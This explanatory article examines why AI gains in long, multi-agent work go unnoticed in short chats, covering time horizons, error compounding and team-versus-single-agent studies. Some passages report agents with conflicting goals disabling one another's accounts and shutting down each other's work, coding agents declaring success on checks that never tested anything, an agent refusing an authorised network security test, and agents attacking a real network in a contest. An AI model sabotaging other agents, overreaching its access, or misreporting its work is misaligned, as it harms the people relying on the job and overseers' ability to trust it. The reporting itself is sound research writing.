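# Why AI gains in long, multi-agent work go unnoticed in everyday use

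## What does it mean for an AI gain to be hidden from ordinary users?

The strongest AI systems of 2026 can work for many hours on a single job, such as writing software, searching for proofs or doing research, and several copies of a system often divide the job among them. Most people instead ask AI a short question and get a short answer. An improvement that makes AI much better at long jobs can leave its short answers looking much as they did a year earlier, so two people can report their own experience honestly and still disagree completely about what AI can do. It is disputed whether that disagreement leads people to misjudge AI, and its dangers in particular.

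Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, described the split in a widely quoted post in April 2026. At the time, people were laughing at videos of OpenAI's free voice assistant, Advanced Voice Mode, getting simple questions wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash, when the car has to be there to be washed. Meanwhile, the company's paid coding agent, Codex, could spend an hour coherently restructuring an entire code base, or find and exploit vulnerabilities in computer systems. Simon Willison, a programmer who quoted the post on his blog, pointed out that the voice assistant ran on a much older and weaker model than people would expect. When a user asked for its knowledge cutoff, it answered April 2024.

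Karpathy had two explanations. The first is that people judge AI by old or free models. *The three realities of AI* (Axios, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that many let a single session with the free tier of ChatGPT define their view. The second is that recent progress has concentrated in programming, mathematics and other technical work, where a computer can check the answers during training and business customers pay well. Someone who buys the most expensive plan and uses it for searches, letters and advice will therefore still miss most of what is new. On his account, people who laugh at the voice assistant and people who watch an agent finish days of programming talk past each other, though both are describing real products.

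The contrast between the voice assistant and the coding agent is vivid, but the two differ in model, price, task and time allowed, so it cannot show how much each difference contributes. Karpathy is also an extreme case. Axios reports that he spends 16 hours a day giving commands to groups of agents, and he writes in his own post that heavy technical users are most prone to "AI psychosis".

### Models, agents and harnesses

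A *model* is the trained program in an AI product that takes in text and produces more of it. GPT, Claude and Gemini are families of models. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. Models read and write in *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and developers bill heavy users by the token.

An *agent* is a model working in a loop. It uses a tool, for example to run a program or open a file, reads the result, and picks its next action, repeating this until it stops. The software around it is the *harness*, which gives the model tools, memory, instructions and limits. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, compares it to the harness that lets a horse's strength pull a cart. Codex provides a harness for OpenAI's models, and Claude Code provides one for Anthropic's. A model can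 do much more in a good harness than in a bare chat window, so people who judge "the AI" are often judging the model and harness together.

Agents can also start other agents. An *orchestrator* divides a job among *subagents* that it starts, then combines their results. Mollick (2026) produced his illustrations in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* this way. He typed a couple of sentences to an orchestrator, which started and instructed other agents, and they finished in minutes what he estimated was several hours of work. The exchange looked like a conversation with one agent, so even someone who uses a team of agents may not notice that there is more than one.

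An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task, and the agent may finish much faster. Early in 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI. At the 50% rate, that means the model would complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled programmer a day and a half of work. Newer models have since exceeded 12 hours.

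Last, a *dangerous capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said it will require stronger safeguards. One example is enough skill to give real help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. A test of whether a model has reached that level could miss the same abilities that a casual user misses if it gives the model too little time or a poor harness.

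### Four ways to miss a gain

An AI gain can be hidden from ordinary users because their tasks are too short to show it, they use a weaker model or setting, safeguards block it, or the developer has not released the model.

Short tasks matter most here, because they would hide gains even if everyone had the newest model without restrictions. In January, Willison (2026) described the models of the previous November as only incrementally better, yet good enough to cross "an invisible capability line" beyond which many harder coding problems became solvable. People who only ask for much easier things get nothing new from that improvement. One Useful Thing's *the twilight of the chatbots* cites an experiment by the research group Epoch in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours, at a cost of $251 in tokens, and built a software package that would have taken human engineers between 2 and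 17 weeks. That estimate is very wide, but even two weeks of engineering is far more work than people request in a casual chat.

A gain can be hidden because the user has a weaker model or setting, as with Karpathy's voice assistant. This is common. In *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?*, Bisaha (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR that only 3% of American households pay for AI for personal use. "Setting" here includes the harness and how long the product lets the model think before it answers.

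Safeguards can hide what an AI system is able to do. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 438*, described a contest in which researchers had six existing agents, their own harness called ARTEMIS, and ten human security professionals look for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. In its standard form, Claude Code refused the task. Another agent, Incalmo, stalled during the early survey of the network because its plan was too rigid. Both scored zero, so the scores alone could not show which agent had refused and which had failed. ARTEMIS, in which a supervising agent could start any number of subagents, did about as well as the professionals. Clark concluded that AI systems are "under-elicited", meaning the usual way of running them draws out less than they can do.

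Few people can see what an unreleased model can do. In *Import AI 480*, Clark reports that the start-up Physical Superintelligence ran a non-public Anthropic model on the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem open since 2008 about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system completed a proof on the third day of its run, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The public could not have seen this because the model was not for sale, and even if it had been, hardly anyone leaves a model running for three days.

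A poor result does not always hide a better one. Clark also describes Realtime-Bench, a set of 50 games and web tasks in which models lose points for delay. The best model passed 36% of them in real time. With the clock paused while the models thought, those set to reason at length came closer to 70% or even 80%. For a user who wants an agent to bid in a live auction, 36% is the accurate figure, and no gain is hidden. That figure misleads only someone who takes it as the limit of what the model could do with more time.

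### From free chatbots to teams of agents

Clark was writing about undiscovered abilities as early as March 2023, when OpenAI had just released GPT-4. In a passage that Willison preserved, he said that the model had a "capability overhang", meaning that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything it could do, so nobody knew the full range of plausible misuses. In this version, the abilities are hidden from the developer as well as the public.

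Mollick observed in December 2023, in a passage quoted by Willison (2023), that some people knew about a gain in AI that most others had missed. When he asked audiences who had used the free version of ChatGPT, almost every hand went up. When he asked about GPT-4, then the better model, almost none did. He blamed OpenAI's decision to give away the "bad" AI, which in his view left most people unimpressed by something that a minority thought was a huge deal. However, both products were chatbots, and a month's subscription would have closed most of that gap. The term "capability overhang" has since shifted toward Mollick's sense too. Mimsical's *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement*, a newsletter piece that cites him as an authority, uses it for the distance between what AI can already do and what most people do with it.

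By December 2025, a subscription was no longer enough to see what AI could do. In "Silent Sirens, Flashing For Us All", an essay in Import AI 438, Clark writes that most people see AI as forgettable images in a feed or a source of advice on roasting a turkey, and that the advances stay "mostly hidden from you". To see them, a person needs curiosity, affordable access, the ability to turn curiosity into a task, and free time, and each requirement excludes more people. One evening, while his children slept, Clark asked Claude Code to simulate predators and prey in a computer-generated world. It took about five minutes, whereas something similar had taken him several weeks a decade earlier, when he was teaching himself to program. He spent some hours adding to the simulation and admits that some of the code was "pretty ghastly". He expected that by the summer of 2026 many people who work with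 frontier systems would feel they lived in a parallel world.

This is one evening's experience, from a founder of the company that sells the product, but it helps clarify what had hidden the gain. The agent ran for only five minutes, so the size of the request mattered more than the length of the run. A model won't do several weeks of work until somebody thinks to ask for it.

Expert advice has moved in the same direction. Willison (2026) noticed in July that Mollick's regular guide to choosing an AI, which had been all about chat a year before, now dealt mainly with systems that do many hours of human work in one go. Mollick had expected that people would need to design teams of agents carefully, much as they design companies, but he later conceded in *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) that the agents learned to organise themselves. If he is right, Clark's funnel should widen somewhat,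 since running a team of agents now takes less skill.

The gap has not widened evenly. In late November, Mollick (2026) reported in *The Organizational AI Gap* that executives in several industries had told him a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive, while the companies around them struggled to keep up. Nobody appears to have measured these gains, and executives who have spent heavily on AI are not neutral. But in their accounts, the gap is between colleagues in the same building, who can presumably buy the same tools.

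### Four claims that can come apart

People who worry about hidden gains usually go straight from "most users have not seen this" to "society is unprepared for the danger". This inference combines four claims, and each could be true even if the next is false.

1. The gains exist: frontier models have improved far more on long and multi-agent work than short use reveals.
2. Most people do not see them.
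3. People therefore misjudge what AI can do.
4. The misjudgment affects decisions about dangerous capabilities.

The gains are easiest to confirm where a computer can check the result, as with the three-day proof. Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who reviewed the year's evidence that AI progress is speeding up, found it impressive but less decisive than it first looks, because models still struggle with complex real-world work. The experiments that test this are unusual, and include a real café and shop managed by AI. If the gains are limited to well-defined problems, casual users who haven't noticed them are missing less than Karpathy thinks.

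Whether most people see the gains depends partly on how many people use agents, and the household figure can miss some of them. It leaves out, for example, an employee who directs agents on an employer's account but doesn't pay for AI at home.

The third claim depends heavily on the inference marked by "therefore". A *perception gap* is the difference between what a group believes AI can do and what the best evidence shows, and a person can hold accurate beliefs about a machine without ever having run it. Besides power users and doubters, Axios describes a third group, "resisters", who understand AI, think they know where it is going and want no part of it. This description isn't based on a survey, but it is a reason not to treat hostility as ignorance. Doubters may also be right about the risks of using AI to write software. Willison (2026) relays an argument that sceptics inside software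 companies are "also not wrong", since engineers who ship code faster than anyone can read it end up with systems that nobody understands.

People who know AI well can misjudge it too. In October 2025 Karpathy said that agents "just don't work" and would need about a decade. By February 2026 he was saying that coding agents had basically worked since December. The change is partly a matter of definition, because in October he meant something like a human employee, as Willison noted at the time. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, predicted in January 2026 that time horizons would reach roughly 24 hours by the end of the year. According to Clark, METR's 12-hour result soon convinced her that she had been much too conservative.

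A small number of people make decisions about danger, and they may know much more than the public does. One Useful Thing mentions that by June 2026 government interventions had temporarily cut off access to two of the most powerful models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6. The officials who intervened had plainly noticed something. Mollick calls such policy changes "sudden and improvised", which would fit equally well whether officials had noticed a capability late or the capability had only recently appeared.

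## How do long runs and teams of agents get more out of a model?

The same model that answers questions in a chat may also work on a proof for days. In a long run it does much more work before it stops, and other copies of it may share the job. A team's better results could come from sharing the job or from doing far more total work than one agent normally does. In experiments that separate these two causes, much of the gain comes from the extra work.

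### One agent's loop

In an agent's loop, the model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and the model rereads the conversation before writing the next command. The run ends when the model reports that the task is finished or when the run reaches a limit on time, money or tokens. If the agent's code fails, the model gets the error message and can try again, whereas someone who asks for the same code in a plain chat gets the first attempt.

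The conversation is the agent's working memory, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When the window is nearly full, the harness usually *compacts* the conversation by replacing the older part with a summary. The agent loses whatever details the summary leaves out, unless it has saved them elsewhere. Long runs therefore depend on the agent keeping its code in files, and its plans and open problems in notes. Tests also help, because an agent with no record of why it wrote a function can still run them to check whether the function works.

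Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, measured how well agents keep making progress during long runs. Their agents built whole programs from a specification, and hidden tests scored the results. In ProgramBench, one of the two benchmarks, agents could also run a finished version of the program and compare it with their own. For three hard programs, Lyu and colleagues took the code of an agent that had worked for 8 to 12 hours and was barely improving. One agent continued the old conversation, with automatic compaction. Another started an empty conversation every three hours and had only the files to work from.

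In all six comparisons (three programs, two models), the agent that started with an empty conversation was ahead over the first hour. By the end the two agents were usually close, except on a tool for viewing the differences between files. The continuing agent spent its first hour there on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. Agents that started afresh read the notes and the manual, tried many options, and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. Lyu and colleagues call the underlying problem *context rot*, where the agent keeps making small edits to the same code as the conversation grows, with little improvement.

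Many agents stop long before this becomes a problem. Lyu and colleagues read 17 runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone on hard programs, and every run ended right after one of the agent's own checks had passed. For one database tool, those checks had never connected to a database. An added instruction to try out the finished program thoroughly before writing a new one raised the average score on hard programs by 6.7 percentage points, but cost 50% more. The median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few programs account for most of the improvement.

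The newer GPT-6.1 Sol did not need the instruction. It worked for 67 minutes on average, against 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and passed 73.5% of the hidden tests instead of 56.4%. It is also a better model in other ways, so the extra time doesn't explain all of the improvement. But part of it seems to come from how long the model keeps checking its work, which it can't do in a single question and answer.

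### How a team divides a job

An orchestrator runs in the same kind of loop, with an extra tool for starting subagents. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, describes the arrangement that Claude Code, Codex and similar harnesses share. Each subagent starts with an empty conversation, receives a message describing its part of the job and often has a restricted set of tools. It runs its own loop and returns a result. Its searches and failed attempts stay in its conversation, so the orchestrator's memory fills more slowly, but the orchestrator receives only what the subagent reports.

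Reports use tokens too. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, counts a message of *m* tokens as roughly 2*m* because one agent writes it and another reads it. All the reports that an agent merges must also fit in its context window. Twenty reports of 5,000 tokens each would take up 100,000 tokens, so very large teams tend to need shared files or a database.

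Merging is harder when the parts affect one another. In their longest runs, Lyu and colleagues told the orchestrator to give each subagent files that no other subagent would write to, and to have each one test its part before returning it. They also told the orchestrator to keep joining the parts and testing the whole program while the subagents worked.

Long runs and teams of agents get more out of a model through more serial work, more parallel attempts, and division of labour. In serial work, one agent keeps going, and each step builds on the last. Some jobs can only be done this way, because the second step can't start until the result of the first is known. Serial work has diminishing returns, as with the agents that had almost stopped improving after 8 hours.

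A model can make several attempts at the same task in parallel. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 88%. This helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested three agents running at once on machine-learning engineering tasks. Their best submission improved, but the agents were bad at identifying it, and the submissions they chose were about as good as before.

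Division of labour gives each agent a different part of the job, and its clearest benefit is speed. NL2Repo, the other benchmark Lyu and colleagues used, has agents write Python libraries and tests each module separately. After five minutes, teams passed 47% of the tests and single agents 17%, but teams finished only 3 percentage points ahead. Teams had no early lead on ProgramBench, because nothing worked until the orchestrator wrote the file that connects the modules.

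*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell which jobs divide well. It maps a run as a graph of steps that depend on one another, then identifies single links whose removal would split the graph into independent pieces. Loosely connected work, which has such links, tended to benefit from subagents. One agent often handled tightly connected work better, and a larger pool of agents did not reliably help.

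### The two Fermat runs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but until 2026 nobody had written a complete version that a computer could check. Writing such a version, known as formalisation, suits teams of agents. The proof checker Lean checks whether each attempt works, so the agents can easily identify a successful one. A long proof also consists of many smaller statements, and once the agents have agreed on a statement, one can prove it while others build on it.

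Even so, the first attempts failed. Anthropic says that the agents had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), a page from DAPLab, the Columbia University lab that built the platform used in the successful run, adds that the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work.

The platform, Prove2Me, keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Agents use the graph to decide what to prove next, so none of them has to remember the whole project. The platform stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up checking, and gives each statement a plain-English description to help agents find and reuse that statement.

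Dozens of agents using Prove2Me finished the job in 11 days in August 2026. They ran on an unreleased model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, wrote about 6 billion tokens, and produced 13 million lines of Lean containing some 29,500 intermediate theorems. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, one agent would have needed nearly two years just to write that many tokens. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose Columbia group designed the platform, occasionally told the agents what to prioritise. The agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument, and their new contribution was checking it in Lean.

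Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account, shows how much the agents had to check one another. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, others usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones early. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. The agents also underestimated their own speed. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, but they finished it that evening.

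Prove2Me had checked each proof only against the statements directly beneath it, so the team rebuilt the whole proof outside the platform, and two independent checking tools accepted it. The proof is correct but repetitive. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess it about two weeks later, Claude reported that roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The agents had proved each theorem in isolation, which let them work in parallel but meant they kept redoing one another's groundwork.

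In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a second run, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent and 999 helpers, running on an early version of Fable 5.2, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. They used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the first run, and their proof was one-seventh as long.

Each agent worked on its own virtual machine with no internet access. Each agent had a command line, a file editor, Lean with its main library, and Git, a standard system for combining changes to code. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The researchers had first put whole teams on one machine, but they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs with about 100 agents because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

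The second team had a large head start. Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), with a one-line description of each. It also received the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas the first run had proved. The first team had to work out its own definitions and intermediate steps. The harness also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of how much time was left, each encouraging it to keep going.

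Martin and colleagues call this a "toy experiment". It is good evidence that a thousand agents can organise themselves with general tools when the job suits them. But the model was newer and the team had less left to work out, so the shorter time doesn't show how much the extra agents contributed.

### Does a team beat one agent on the same budget?

A team of agents usually doesn't outperform a single agent on the same budget, unless the job splits into parts that need little from one another. Much of the enthusiasm for teams comes from a comparison in which the budgets were not equal. In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described the design of Claude's Research feature. According to The Decoder, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 devised a strategy and started several subagents, running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, to search in parallel. Another subagent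 handled citations. In Anthropic's internal tests, this system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Willison (2025) had been sceptical of such systems but changed his mind after reading the post.

However, *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding harnesses, cites an Anthropic figure that systems of this kind use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Lyu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in the research system's performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore be what any system would get from using more tokens.

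Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to remove this advantage. They compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. Every system had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and how much the worst and best kinds of team changed it. These changes are relative, so +81% means success rose from 35% to 63%.

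| Task | One agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web browsing | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Workplace tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents. One agent can read regulatory news while a second studies company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator needs only their conclusions. In the Minecraft task, however, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used its budget on messages.

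Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. In simplified form, the formula they fitted to all 260 results makes the benefit of adding agents proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the single agent's success rate on a standardised scale. The benefit reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%. That figure is uncertain, because the margin of error on the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The rule also fits the table only loosely, since a single agent scored below 45% on three of the benchmarks but teams gained a lot on just one of them. Having room to improve is therefore not enough for a team to help much. In the journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call the threshold a practical selection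 rule and not a universal principle.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do well, based on the data processing inequality from information theory. Roughly, a message can't contain more information about the original material than its sender had, and it may contain less. A single agent that sees everything avoids this loss. In the paper's experiments, one agent matched or beat teams given the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require chaining several facts together. The argument is weaker for very long jobs, where context rot keeps a single agent from making good use of everything it has seen.

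Teams did worse still in customer service. Yang and Shi (2026) ran about 7,950 simulated conversations for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* The team of agents had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that handled the database, and an adviser on company policy. With its output tokens capped at a level based on a single agent's use, the team scored 28 points lower than the single agent on average. It scored 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain. Without the cap, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times its median tokens.

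Yang and Shi acknowledge that their team of agents had a serious handicap. The orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and in about three quarters of the cases where the database agent was ordered to change a record, it did not follow the order exactly. The result is strong evidence against that design but weaker evidence against teams of agents in general.

Lyu and colleagues come closest to testing what people can buy now, since they used the subagents built into Codex. On randomly chosen programs, allowing subagents raised the final score by about 1 to 5 points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better. Two runs of the same setup on the same program differed by about 7 points on average, so the gain in final score is small compared with chance variation.

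Subagents helped more on hard ProgramBench programs, but it is unclear whether better models will need them less, because the samples are small and the results conflict. Across sixteen hard programs, the average gain from using a team fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, apparently because the newer model checks more of its own work when it works alone. But across the ten hard programs in the random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 points with the older model to 8.4 with the newer one.

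When Lyu and colleagues made both the team and the single agent keep working for many hours, the team eventually overtook the single agent at equal cost on two of three programs, though clearly on only one. The team's code was also better organised, with more files and shorter functions. But much of the team's late advantage seems to come from each subagent starting with an empty conversation. A single agent given the same code and an empty conversation did about as well as a new team at equal cost. For most programming, then, a team mainly adds speed, and a user who never starts one misses much less than a user who never lets a single agent work for an hour.

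### Where coordination breaks down

Teams do badly when agents depend on one another's unfinished work. *CooperBench* (January 2026), a test of coding agents, found that cooperating agents performed much worse than one agent with the same total workload. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and that coordination overhead came to dominate as teams grew. The second Fermat run used a thousand agents, so the best team size evidently depends on the job and on how the agents share it.

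Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) covers jobs of both kinds. In one that splits easily, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, sharing a forum and reviewing one another's findings. Using the model Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of its finds were in places the independent agents hadn't been told to search. Within the same code, the two methods were comparable. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so each method found flaws that the other missed.

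Results were much worse when Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Agents running the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but abandoned many of them because of conflicts. The share that made it into the game fell steeply as the teams grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by hardly touching one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes.

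All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, so a hierarchy like the one in the second Fermat run is not enough by itself. The Fermat agents also had Lean to reject work that didn't fit, but no program can reject a game for being dull.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". This weakens the case for parallel attempts, because similar attempts are worth much less than independent ones. Agents that act alike can also overwhelm shared resources. In another experiment, agents competing for space in a job queue checked it up to 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted.

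Groups of agents can fail to use what their members know. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while each decisive fact in favour of the better one was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%.

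Anthropic also gave agents goals that could not all be met. It told each of three agents to rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling it about the others. Each agent soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of those runs, one agent had locked the others out first.

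## Why does a much better model look the same in a short chat?

A long job has many steps, and one bad step can ruin it. A model that makes slightly fewer mistakes per step can therefore finish much longer jobs, but someone who asks it for a single step will hardly notice the improvement. Developers can also train models most effectively on work that a computer can check, and much of what people discuss with chatbots can't be checked that way.

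### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step of a job right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the job. It then completes a job of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. The table compares a model that gets 99% of steps right with one that gets 99.9% right.

| Steps in the job | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
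| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

Someone who asks each model 30 one-step questions has a 72% chance of seeing no mistakes from either model. On a 500-step job, the weaker model almost always fails and the stronger one usually succeeds.

A model completes a job of *n* steps half the time when *pⁿ* = 0.5, or *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. That is 69 steps for the weaker model and 693 for the stronger one, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

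*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain why progress can seem to slow on short tests while models keep finishing longer jobs. To double the length of job it can finish, a model has to halve its error rate. Starting from 99% accuracy per step, it needs about 99.5% for the first doubling and 99.75% for the second. Each gain on a one-step test is half the size of the last, but it doubles the length of job the model can finish.

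### Errors that spread and errors that agents repair

The formula ignores the fact that real agents can notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of them, it does as well as an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right the first time. A model can therefore become much better at long jobs just by getting better at checking its work. This improvement doesn't show in a plain chat, which ends with the first attempt.

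The error rate can also change during a job. Sinha and colleagues measured this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

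Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Either the conversation's length or the model's earlier mistakes could have caused this, so Sinha and colleagues edited the history to separate the two. Very large models stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns when the researchers corrected every earlier answer, but made more mistakes when they inserted wrong ones. They call this effect of earlier mistakes *self-conditioning*, and larger models were no less prone to it. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

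Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, none of the models tested could reliably add up more than six numbers from the dictionary. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 at 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. A user who asked each model to add up five numbers couldn't tell that GPT-5 could handle 18 times as many as Gemini. These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task, though, and real work has many more ways to go wrong and more chances to recover.

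Even with reasoning, a step can be harder inside a long job than on its own. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two open reasoning models a task in which a program could check every step. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the same opening steps when the task went on for twice as long than when it ended there. The longer lists the models had to read seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. So someone who tries one piece of a long job in a chat may overestimate how well the model would handle that piece as part of the whole.

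### The same effect on a time-horizon curve

METR, the nonprofit that estimates time horizons, doesn't count steps. It gives agents about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and records how often they succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵇ*)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope *b* controls how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer.

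If *b* is 1, models with horizons of 2 hours and 16 hours succeed on a two-minute task 98.4% and 99.8% of the time, respectively, a difference few users would notice. On an eight-hour task, they succeed 20% and 67% of the time.

A slope of 1 roughly fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Newer models can have shallower curves. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) imply a slope of roughly 0.6. With that slope, the two imaginary models would score 92% and 98% on the two-minute task, and 30% and 60% on the eight-hour one. The gap is still much wider on the long task, but an attentive user might notice the difference on short ones.

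However, the shallow slope may be partly an artefact. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9.

Estimates for the best models are also very uncertain. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, and some are wider. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to figures quoted in *How to game the METR plot*. The main reason is that METR has few long tasks, and none over 30 hours, so a handful of results can change the estimate a lot. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that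 are public reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Human completion times are noisy too, and METR suspects that it overestimates the length of most of its longest tasks. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It also stops each run at a token and time limit, which can affect the estimate.

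The formula has another weakness, which matters more for everyday users. It assumes that making a task ten times longer always adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and uses results from 26 models on 228 METR tasks to estimate how difficulty depends on the time a human needs. Difficulty rose steadily for tasks of up to about 2 minutes and again for tasks longer than about 30 minutes, but barely rose in between. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

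If everyday work behaves like METR's software tasks, half-hour requests are hardly more difficult for the model than two-minute ones. A stronger model would clearly do better only on requests for well over half an hour of skilled work. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their corrections mostly affect older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

### Do agents fail because errors pile up?

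Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that compounding errors could explain METR's results. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, this is called a *constant hazard rate*. The agent's 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

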